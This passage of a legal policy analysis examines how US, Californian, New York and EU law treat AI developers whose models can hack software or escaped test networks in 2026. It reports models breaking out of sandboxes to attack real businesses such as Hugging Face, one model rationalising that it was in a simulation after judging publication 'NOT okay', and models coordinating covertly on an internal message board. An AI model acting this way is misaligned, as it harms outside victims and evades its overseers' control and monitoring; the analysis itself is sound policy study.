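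A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the models' reasoning counted as the company's. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real business and carried on. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. But a model is neither a legal person nor an employee, so a court would need a new theory to attribute its reasoning to the company.

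A case against the developers could more realistically rest on what they knew. OpenAI's technical report in August revealed warning signs from weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers also found that the models had been using an internal message board to help each other before the breach, without the company's knowledge. Ignoring a warning may be careless or even reckless, but that is not the same as intending the result. But a developer that knows its models leave the test network and attack strangers, and runs the same test again without fixing it, may struggle to convince a jury that it did not intend the next intrusion.

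AISI's position is a little more awkward because it chose to leave the internet connection open. It did not anticipate that the agents would use the connection against real people, and it has admitted that it was too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. Liability under British law also depends on the tester's state of mind, because the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised.

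Victims can also sue under the US statute, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. They must still prove a violation, so intent matters here too, and the statute rules out claims for negligent software design. Victims would probably do better with an ordinary negligence claim under state law, which requires only carelessness.

### How an intrusion fits a self-disclosure program

A developer whose model has broken into a stranger's computer has a possible crime to disclose to the Justice Department under its March 2026 disclosure policy. The Department's earlier invitation to disclose "potential wrongdoing" suits a company that has found a break-in in its records but does not yet know who, if anyone, is criminally responsible.

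Anthropic could probably have met the policy's demand for promptness, since it told two of the victims within three days of finding the intrusions. It could also have shown remediation. It traced the cause, introduced monitors that can block a model's actions as they happen, and set new requirements for outside testing companies. (A post on a company's website is not a report to a prosecutor, so it would have had to make a separate submission.)

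The other companies would have had more trouble with timing. OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and Meta and Google spoke only after journalists had the story. Extreme Networks did not get a declination because it disclosed only days before the press did.

A developer that reports promptly may still gain nothing, because prosecutors have no charge to decline if nobody intended the access. The policy is most useful to a developer with real doubts about its own conduct, such as one whose managers had ignored repeated reports that models were reaching the internet.

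This creates strange incentives. A model's ability to break into computers is the same whether or not the test network is properly sealed, but the developer has a possible violation to bring to the program only if it leaves a connection open. The intrusion may also be less informative than the sealed test. Anthropic's models got in by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, which reveals little about the limits of their ability. A government would learn more from the example finding. State reporting laws also distinguish events from abilities, and whether an intrusion like these is reportable under California's SB 53 depends on how the law defines a critical safety incident.

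### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks. On 14 October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency sought documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

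On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day and said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026)).

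This inquiry apparently began before the July disclosures. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that it was already under way when OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* gives the starting date only as "this summer", which is consistent with Walker's account. The disclosures may well have influenced the October subpoenas, since these covered security incidents, but the FTC has not explained its reasons.

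The two companies that received the October subpoenas had published their own accounts, while Meta and Google had waited for the press. The companies may not have been chosen because they published, since the FTC has said it will send demands to more organisations and the list may be incomplete. OpenAI's account was also not wholly voluntary, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack.

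In early October the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body co-chaired by FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them. Curi described the mandate as a response to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. The mandate applies "when incidents occur", so it would presumably not require the example developer to report what its model can do.

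### Legislators and lawsuits

Members of Congress reacted quickly to the disclosures. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Lieu said the Hugging Face incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model that could cause catastrophic harm, and would require reports of certain incidents. A company that disobeyed a shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In August, after Meta's statement, the Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester (2026) sent a letter calling for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations.

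The intrusions soon led to litigation. Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach. On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the breach, accusing the company of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice". OpenAI's disclosure made that lawsuit much easier to bring because it identified whose models were responsible. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general had asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. At least part of the evidence for that request came from journalists. It cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents, some of which were not publicly known.

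On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed a broader suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the complaint relies on documented cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, and on the companies' acknowledgements that their technology could someday destroy humanity.

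The plaintiffs sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the pursuit of superintelligence and the use of AI systems to improve themselves among the practices the complaint calls unlawful. Under this law, a court can order a company to stop an unfair practice but cannot award damages. Private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property, which may be hard for advocacy groups suing over a future catastrophe.

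For a developer deciding whether to report a capability, the more troubling part of the complaint is its use of executives' warnings. The plaintiffs treat these warnings as admissions, and a warning about what a technology might do resembles the example finding much more than a break-in does. But executives had been warning of catastrophe in interviews and essays for years, so withholding particular test results would not have removed this evidence. There is no public evidence that a particular disclosure prompted the November suit.

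There is also no good evidence so far that these consequences have made developers disclose less. After the state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic disclosed its fourth intrusion and promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was halting the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done poorly in safety tests. Both companies made these announcements before the October subpoenas, so their later behaviour could differ. Google's silence is not much evidence of fear either, because its intrusions happened in May, two months before the first of the other disclosures. A chilling effect would be hard to see from outside in any case, because companies rarely announce that they have decided not to report a finding.

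### Protecting the test itself

Governments can also protect testers from prosecution for the test itself, whether or not they report the result. In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer. The policy does not cover people who look for flaws to extort the owner.

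The example developer does not need this policy, because it is testing its own computers with full permission. A developer whose model escapes would have trouble relying on the policy. The developer was not researching the stranger's computer, and prosecutors might doubt that a test with an unchecked internet connection was "designed" to avoid harm.

The policy mainly helps outside researchers who probe other people's systems, and even they cannot be sure that it covers work on AI. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs reward programs for people who report software flaws, said that the Department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). A researcher who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison has found a safety problem, but perhaps not a security flaw as the policy uses the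 term. HackerOne has responded with a set of promises that companies can make not to pursue such researchers. The Department's policy is also only an instruction to federal prosecutors. It does not bind state prosecutors, the FTC or victims who sue, and the Department can withdraw it.

British law created a more serious problem for people who wanted to test whether an image model could produce child sexual abuse imagery. Making or possessing such an image is a crime even if a computer generated it, so a tester who succeeded would have committed an offence. A developer therefore could not safely check for the ability before release, and might learn of it only after somebody had used the model to make the images.

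In November 2025 the UK government proposed a testing defence as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. It would let ministers authorise selected AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests under set conditions. An authorised tester who kept to the conditions would have a defence against prosecution. The government also intended the tests to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

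A statutory defence is more dependable than a charging policy because a court has to apply it whatever the prosecutor thinks. It is also narrower, since it protects only testers whom ministers have approved, and only for the kinds of material the law names. Legislators could use the same design for tests of weapons knowledge, whose results may themselves be restricted. Such a defence would be of little help to the developer in the example, whose test was lawful from the start.

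## California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed it

In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Since January 2026 it has required companies that train the most powerful models to report certain events to California and to publish some of what they know about the risks. The developer in the example would have no incident to report under the act. Its finding might still reach state officials in a confidential summary, or the public when the developer releases the model, but the developer would largely control the timing and the detail. The act also does not protect the developer if someone later uses the report against it.

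### Who has to report

The act applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must publish the results of their risk assessments or send summaries about internal use to the state.

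In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to be above the computing threshold, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. As training becomes more efficient, a company may be able to build a model like the one in the example without crossing the threshold. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. This section assumes that the example developer is a large frontier developer, which has the most extensive duties.

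### How the bill narrowed in 2025

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues, recommended a reporting system for "adverse events", with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It treated what companies learn about their models through internal risk assessments separately, as a matter of transparency, and cited the tobacco industry as a warning of what happens when companies keep such research to themselves.

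The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, quotes an early version of the bill that defined "dangerous capability" to include the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The example developer's model, which can break into widely used software, fits this definition almost exactly. The developer still would not have had to report the capability as an incident under that version, because the bill used the term only to define catastrophic risk. But the committee proposed amendments that would have required developers to set capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded one.

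By September, Wiener had narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, describes the amendments as "collapsing" the definition of dangerous capabilities into that of catastrophic risk, and notes that some kinds of incident now required actual harm.

| | July 2025 version | September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks that can make a risk catastrophic | Attacks the model conducts or assists | Attacks the model conducts with no meaningful human oversight |
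| Casualties needed for a catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Reportable without harm | Reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer | Reportable outside tests designed to elicit deception | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
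| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summarised for the state in confidence |

The lower casualty figure broadened the definition of catastrophic risk, but the other changes reduced what the government or the public would learn. The change in the first row matters most for the example developer. LawAI reads the final wording as excluding any cyberattack that a person directs, however large, and attacks directed by criminals are one of the main reasons to worry about the example model.

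In a finding at the start of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature wrote that incident reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But a developer that discovers such a capability in a test has no duty to file an incident report about it.

### The four kinds of incident

The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
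2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the company's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test meant to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

A developer must report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report as it learns more.

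The example finding is none of these. Nobody has accessed the weights without permission or suffered harm, and the developer never lost control of the model. Only the fourth kind doesn't require harm, but the example model deceived nobody and did what its testers asked. The developer would also have trouble filling in the date on the form, since a capability doesn't happen on a particular day.

### Where the finding could still appear

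A large frontier developer has two other duties that might lead it to disclose the finding. It must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and gives to the Office in writing. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps the company took under its safety framework.

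| What the developer does with the model | What the act requires | Who learns of the finding, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Releases it, even to selected customers | A transparency report that summarises risk assessments and results | The public, by the day of release |
| Uses it only inside the company | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use | The Office of Emergency Services, up to three months later or on the developer's own schedule |
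| Shelves it | Probably nothing about the finding | Nobody outside the company |

The transparency report would come too late to help software makers prepare. The developer may publish it on the day customers first get the model, so a hospital could learn of the ability at the same time as a criminal with an account. Anthropic gave defenders a head start in April 2026 by offering Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but SB 53 does not require a developer to do this. (A restricted release of that kind would itself seem to count as deployment, because the act covers making a model available to any third party for use.)

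The report could also be brief. A developer may remove material to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies what it removed and keeps the full text for five years. In the example, the company could reasonably withhold the three flaws and the method of combining them. It might only need to state that the model had reached the company's threshold for hacking ability and outline the tests and precautions. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million would not have to publish even that, because its report covers only basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

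The summary for the state covers only risk from internal use. If the company's engineers use the model to write software, its hacking ability is relevant because the model might break out of the systems they run it on. But the risk that a future customer or a thief will misuse the model does not come from internal use, so a developer could describe the escape risk and leave out most of what would interest a hospital or a power company.

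Lawyers for the developer could also dispute whether the finding concerns a catastrophic risk. They could point out that the act covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and argue that a criminal using the model would be overseeing it. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the testers gave the model a goal and it found and combined the flaws by itself. A criminal could presumably also give it a goal and let it run unsupervised. The company must also publish a safety framework that explains the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. If the framework includes a threshold for hacking, the company would find it hard to justify leaving the result out of its release report.

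### Misleading statements and penalties

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is allowed if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

As under securities law, the example developer is safer staying silent than telling a half-truth, but it can stay silent only until it has to write a release report. The ban is wider than the securities and consumer protection rules in one useful respect, because the state does not have to show that the company deceived investors or customers.

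Only California's attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The July version of the bill didn't specify an amount, a later draft set the maximum at $10 million, and the September amendments cut it to $1 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Because these penalties are civil, the Justice Department's self-disclosure policy offers no leniency for a failure to report.

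### Confidential, but not protected

The public cannot obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries through California's Public Records Act. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor may see incident reports, possibly without information that companies call trade secrets. SB 53 lets the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to other state agencies and to the federal government. Before sharing a report, they must seriously consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity.

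The act provides only one of the usual legal protections, confidentiality. It contains no use restriction, so a prosecutor or plaintiff who obtains a report may offer it as evidence. In the hospital's lawsuit, the public records exemption would stop the lawyers from getting the report through an ordinary request to the state, but they could still demand the company's copy before trial. The act also doesn't grant immunity for good-faith reporting, preserve legal privilege over documents a company submits, or limit what federal officials may do with a report. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, a developer might worry most about how federal officials would use its reports, since the Commerce Department did not need a violation to act.

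The confidentiality rules have an odd effect when a report concerns a capability. State staff may read an internal-use summary only if they have a specific need to know, and the provision that lets officials forward incident reports does not mention these summaries. The example finding could therefore reach the Office of Emergency Services, which has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, without reaching the people who need to repair their software.

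A developer could voluntarily write to California's Office of Emergency Services about a dangerous capability that SB 53 does not require it to report. But the act exempts only certain kinds of submission from public records requests. The letter would not be an incident report, and it might not count as a summary of internal-use risk. If it did not, the company would have to rely on general exemptions in California law, such as those for trade secrets, so the letter's confidentiality might be less certain than that of an incident report.

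### What employees may report

The act protects some employees who report dangers, even if nobody has broken the law. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. LawAI observes that the developer has no duty to report the same danger to the Office of Emergency Services, and concludes that the act has placed the responsibility on an unclearly defined group of employees.

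An engineer who ran the tests in the example would probably be a covered employee. She may struggle to show a specific and substantial danger while the model stays on isolated computers, but her case becomes much stronger if her managers decide to release it without safeguards. She would still have to judge whether the danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. LawAI expects this threshold to discourage people from coming forward, and contrasts it with New York's general whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person.

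Because of this mismatch, the company cannot assume that the finding will stay secret, and its managers may prefer to give the state their account first. But they would have no protection if they reported, while the engineer is legally protected from retaliation. Her report might also achieve little. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when there is no violation, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

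SB 53 does not protect many of the people who find dangerous capabilities. The September amendments removed contractors, one of the late changes that led Winshell to title a 2025 piece *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The July version would also have stopped developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that assess catastrophic risk. LawAI found that the final act does not protect these firms from retaliation. The earlier wording would have covered firms like Irregular, which built several of the tests behind the 2026 intrusions.

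The sanctions for retaliation are modest too. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for a violation. An employee can also sue for damages or ask a court to stop the retaliation, and the burden of proof can shift to the employer. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and inform the board every quarter. An employee only needs to act in good faith to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. So, as LawAI points out, someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and then have no claim under this part of the act.

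California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, covered or not, when they report a violation of SB 53 itself. Any engineer could therefore report that the company had missed an incident deadline or published a misleading release report.

### The first year of the act

The test intrusions of summer 2026 were the first public trial of SB 53's definition of an incident. California officials said OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The breach clearly did not qualify as any of the three kinds of incident that require harm, because it caused no known death, injury or catastrophe.

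The deception category is harder to apply. OpenAI's models left their test network and had used an internal message board without the company's knowledge, which looks like evading its monitoring. The test was meant to elicit hacking, so the exception for tests that elicit deception may not apply. But a model can break out through a software flaw without deceiving anyone, and the state would also have to find materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the July wording, OpenAI might have had to report the breach as a loss of control that damaged property, if cleanup costs counted as damage.

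No incident report or enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The reports are confidential, so companies may still have filed some. The Office of Emergency Services must start producing annual summaries in 2027, with the information anonymised and combined. These may show how many incidents it has reviewed, but probably not which companies reported them.

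*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. It advises California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it identifies how to sort that information as one of the choices the state must make early. Its case for the act depends on companies disclosing the evidence behind their safety practices and on officials being able to check it. Officials cannot check a finding like the example if the company can lawfully keep it to itself.

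### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, which defined an incident more broadly than California's law. Developers would have had 72 hours to report certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The events included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of model weights, and the failure of important controls. SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill that was vetoed, had used a similar test.

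OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would probably have qualified, because the models did something nobody asked for and the controls meant to contain them failed. The example finding would not have qualified, even though it is evidence of increased risk, because the model followed its instructions and every control worked. A duty to report evidence of risk can therefore cover a near miss but not a capability, if the evidence has to come from something going wrong.

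New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and the March 2026 amendments brought its text close to SB 53. The amended act appears to use essentially the same four kinds of incident, so developers must report evidence of increased risk without harm mainly when a model deceives them. New York kept its shorter 72-hour deadline and set higher penalties for repeated violations, up to $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The example developer would have no incident to report in New York either.

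According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Illinois has enacted a law with the same main elements: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues also describe the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by SB 53. In September 2026, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, reviewed the state and EU rules and recommended extending mandatory reporting to near misses. The recommendation suggests that the states' reporting duties still largely excluded evidence of risk without harm, though it is only indirect evidence about Illinois.

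*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticised the state laws for not specifying what investigation should follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. If the report concerned a dangerous capability, the important evidence would be the test logs and the exact version of the model, because officials would need both to repeat the test.

These laws also do not cover every model that might have a dangerous capability. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) responded to New York's rules by calling for independent incident reporting on open models and AI agents. They cited a June demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models running on local machines to power a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. The worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. California encourages but does not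 require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the act. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the act to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The word "could" might extend this to the example finding, since the model's laboratory attack would presumably work on other people's computers. But the phrase reads more naturally as requiring that the model did something to an outsider, or nearly did.

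In September, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked the state's Government Operations Agency whether to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control events like those companies had recently disclosed. It also asked about placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large developers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, state safety standards, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

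On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that analysed SB 53, introduced AB 1 to amend it. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the existing threshold, which is more cautious than what officials had said about Hugging Face. AB 1 would make the summer's loss-of-control incidents reportable and shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour where lives are at imminent risk. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and the state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers.

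A wider definition of an incident would still leave out the example finding. The evaluators could make a bigger difference, because someone outside the company might see the test results even if its managers didn't want to report them. How much the government learned would depend on what the evaluators were required to report. The developer would have less choice about disclosure but would face the same risk of lawsuits and orders. AB 1 would add to that risk by letting the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, for instance to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one.

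Neither Newsom's summary nor Bauer-Kahan's mentions any protection for a developer that reports candidly. GovAI's brief recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early and honest reports. Kara proposed them for incidents and near misses, so a legislature would have to extend them to cover a developer whose tests had gone as planned.

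## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

SB 53 mostly requires developers to report harm. The European Union's AI Act also requires the developers of the most powerful models to test them for serious risks, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, and companies that sign it promise to send their test results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The developer in the example would have to describe its finding to the AI Office in detail, but only once it released the model in the EU. The office would have to keep the report confidential, but the developer would get no immunity from fines, orders or lawsuits.

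### Which models the act covers

These duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. Under Article 51, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The act covers more developers than California's law because its threshold is a tenth of California's and it sets no minimum revenue. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.

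Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. A developer can therefore argue that it owes the AI Office little information about an unreleased model, although companies that sign the code of practice accept some obligations that apply before release.

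In July 2026 the EU amended the act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change the articles on notifying the Commission, testing models, reporting incidents, confidentiality and fines for model developers. It postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and gives the AI Office more power over products that developers build on their own models. It also removes a clause that had let the Commission give a code of practice general validity across the EU.

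### Notice that a powerful model exists

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets a criterion for systemic risk or the developer knows that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may arrive before the model is finished. The notice only has to show that the model meets the criterion, and a figure for computing power is usually enough. The example developer would have told the Commission that the model existed, but not that it could break into software.

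Companies that sign the code must also write a safety framework, in which they define tiers of capability for each main risk and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. A company must settle the framework within four weeks of the Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. If tests show that a model has materially new capabilities, the company may have to reassess the framework and send an update. The framework describes procedures in general terms and does not have to contain test results, though an attentive official might guess from a new tier for hacking that something had changed.

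### Serious incidents and near misses

Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
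- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The code sets deadlines for the initial report, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, list them for the staff of AI companies:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
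|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

A company must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

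The example finding is probably not a serious incident, because the model did not malfunction and the tests led to none of the listed results. The word "indirectly" allows a looser link between the model and the harm, but some harm must still occur.

The code uses "near miss" in the ordinary safety sense. Companies do not have to report near misses separately, but they must consider them when assessing risks, and they may have to update a report they have already filed because of one. The example finding is not a near miss either, because the computers were isolated and no outsider was ever in danger.

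The reporting duty is less clear for the test intrusions of summer 2026. The code's list of deadlines includes a cyberattack by a model, but a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four results in the act's own definition of a serious incident. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticised the code for leaving the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report, because its breach of Hugging Face caused no known serious harm and happened during a test involving an unreleased model. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

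Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, normally to national authorities. These systems are products for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical care. Since the 2026 amendments, a company that builds such a product on its own model reports to the AI Office instead, with some exceptions. The main rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product. Article 73 does not apply to the example developer, which has a model but no high-risk system.

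### What the model report must contain

The finding would reach the AI Office through the Safety and Security Model Report, which the code requires for each new systemic-risk model. Signatories must assess four specified risks, including "cyber offence". This covers models that make sophisticated, large-scale attacks much easier, for instance by finding flaws and writing exploits automatically. The example model closely fits that description. Unlike SB 53, the code does not exclude attacks that a person directs.

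The report must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". For the example finding, the AI Office would receive:

- an account of how the testers set up the computers, what tasks they gave the model and how they scored it
- the model's results, compared with those of human specialists where such a comparison applies
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
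- the record of any test run that materially helps explain the risk, which would presumably include the run in which the model combined three flaws
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out

The company must also explain in detail why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and attach any available reports by outside evaluators. This is much more than California would get, as a summary for California could omit the method of attack, while the EU report might show officials how to exploit unrepaired flaws. The code allows redactions only where national security law requires them. A US developer might be able to withhold some details on that ground, but not as trade secrets.

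The report is due by the time the company places the model on the EU market. The company may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and the company immediately sends an interim report. The interim report must justify the release and describe any material change in the wider risks, but it can leave out the detailed test results, which could arrive three weeks after customers get the model.

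| What the developer does with the model | What the AI Office receives under the code |
|---|---|
| Releases it in the EU | The full model report by the day of release, or an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later |
| Releases it only outside the EU | No model report |
| Uses it only inside the company | Probably no model report |
| Shelves it | No model report |

The rules on internal use are unclear. The act's recitals (its explanatory introduction) exempt some purely internal uses of models, but systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. The code still bases the report's deadline on when the model goes on the market, so a company could use a model internally for months before the report was due.

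A company that already sells a model in the EU might reveal something earlier. It must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months if their capabilities have changed. The update must describe in general terms how its future models may differ in capability. The example developer might therefore have to say it expected its next model to be better at hacking, but it would not have to provide the test results.

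The code also prohibits a company from releasing a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. If the example developer withheld its model because it found the hacking ability too alarming, it would not have to file a report. The AI Office could therefore learn less about the findings that most worry developers than about other findings.

### Enforcement since August 2026

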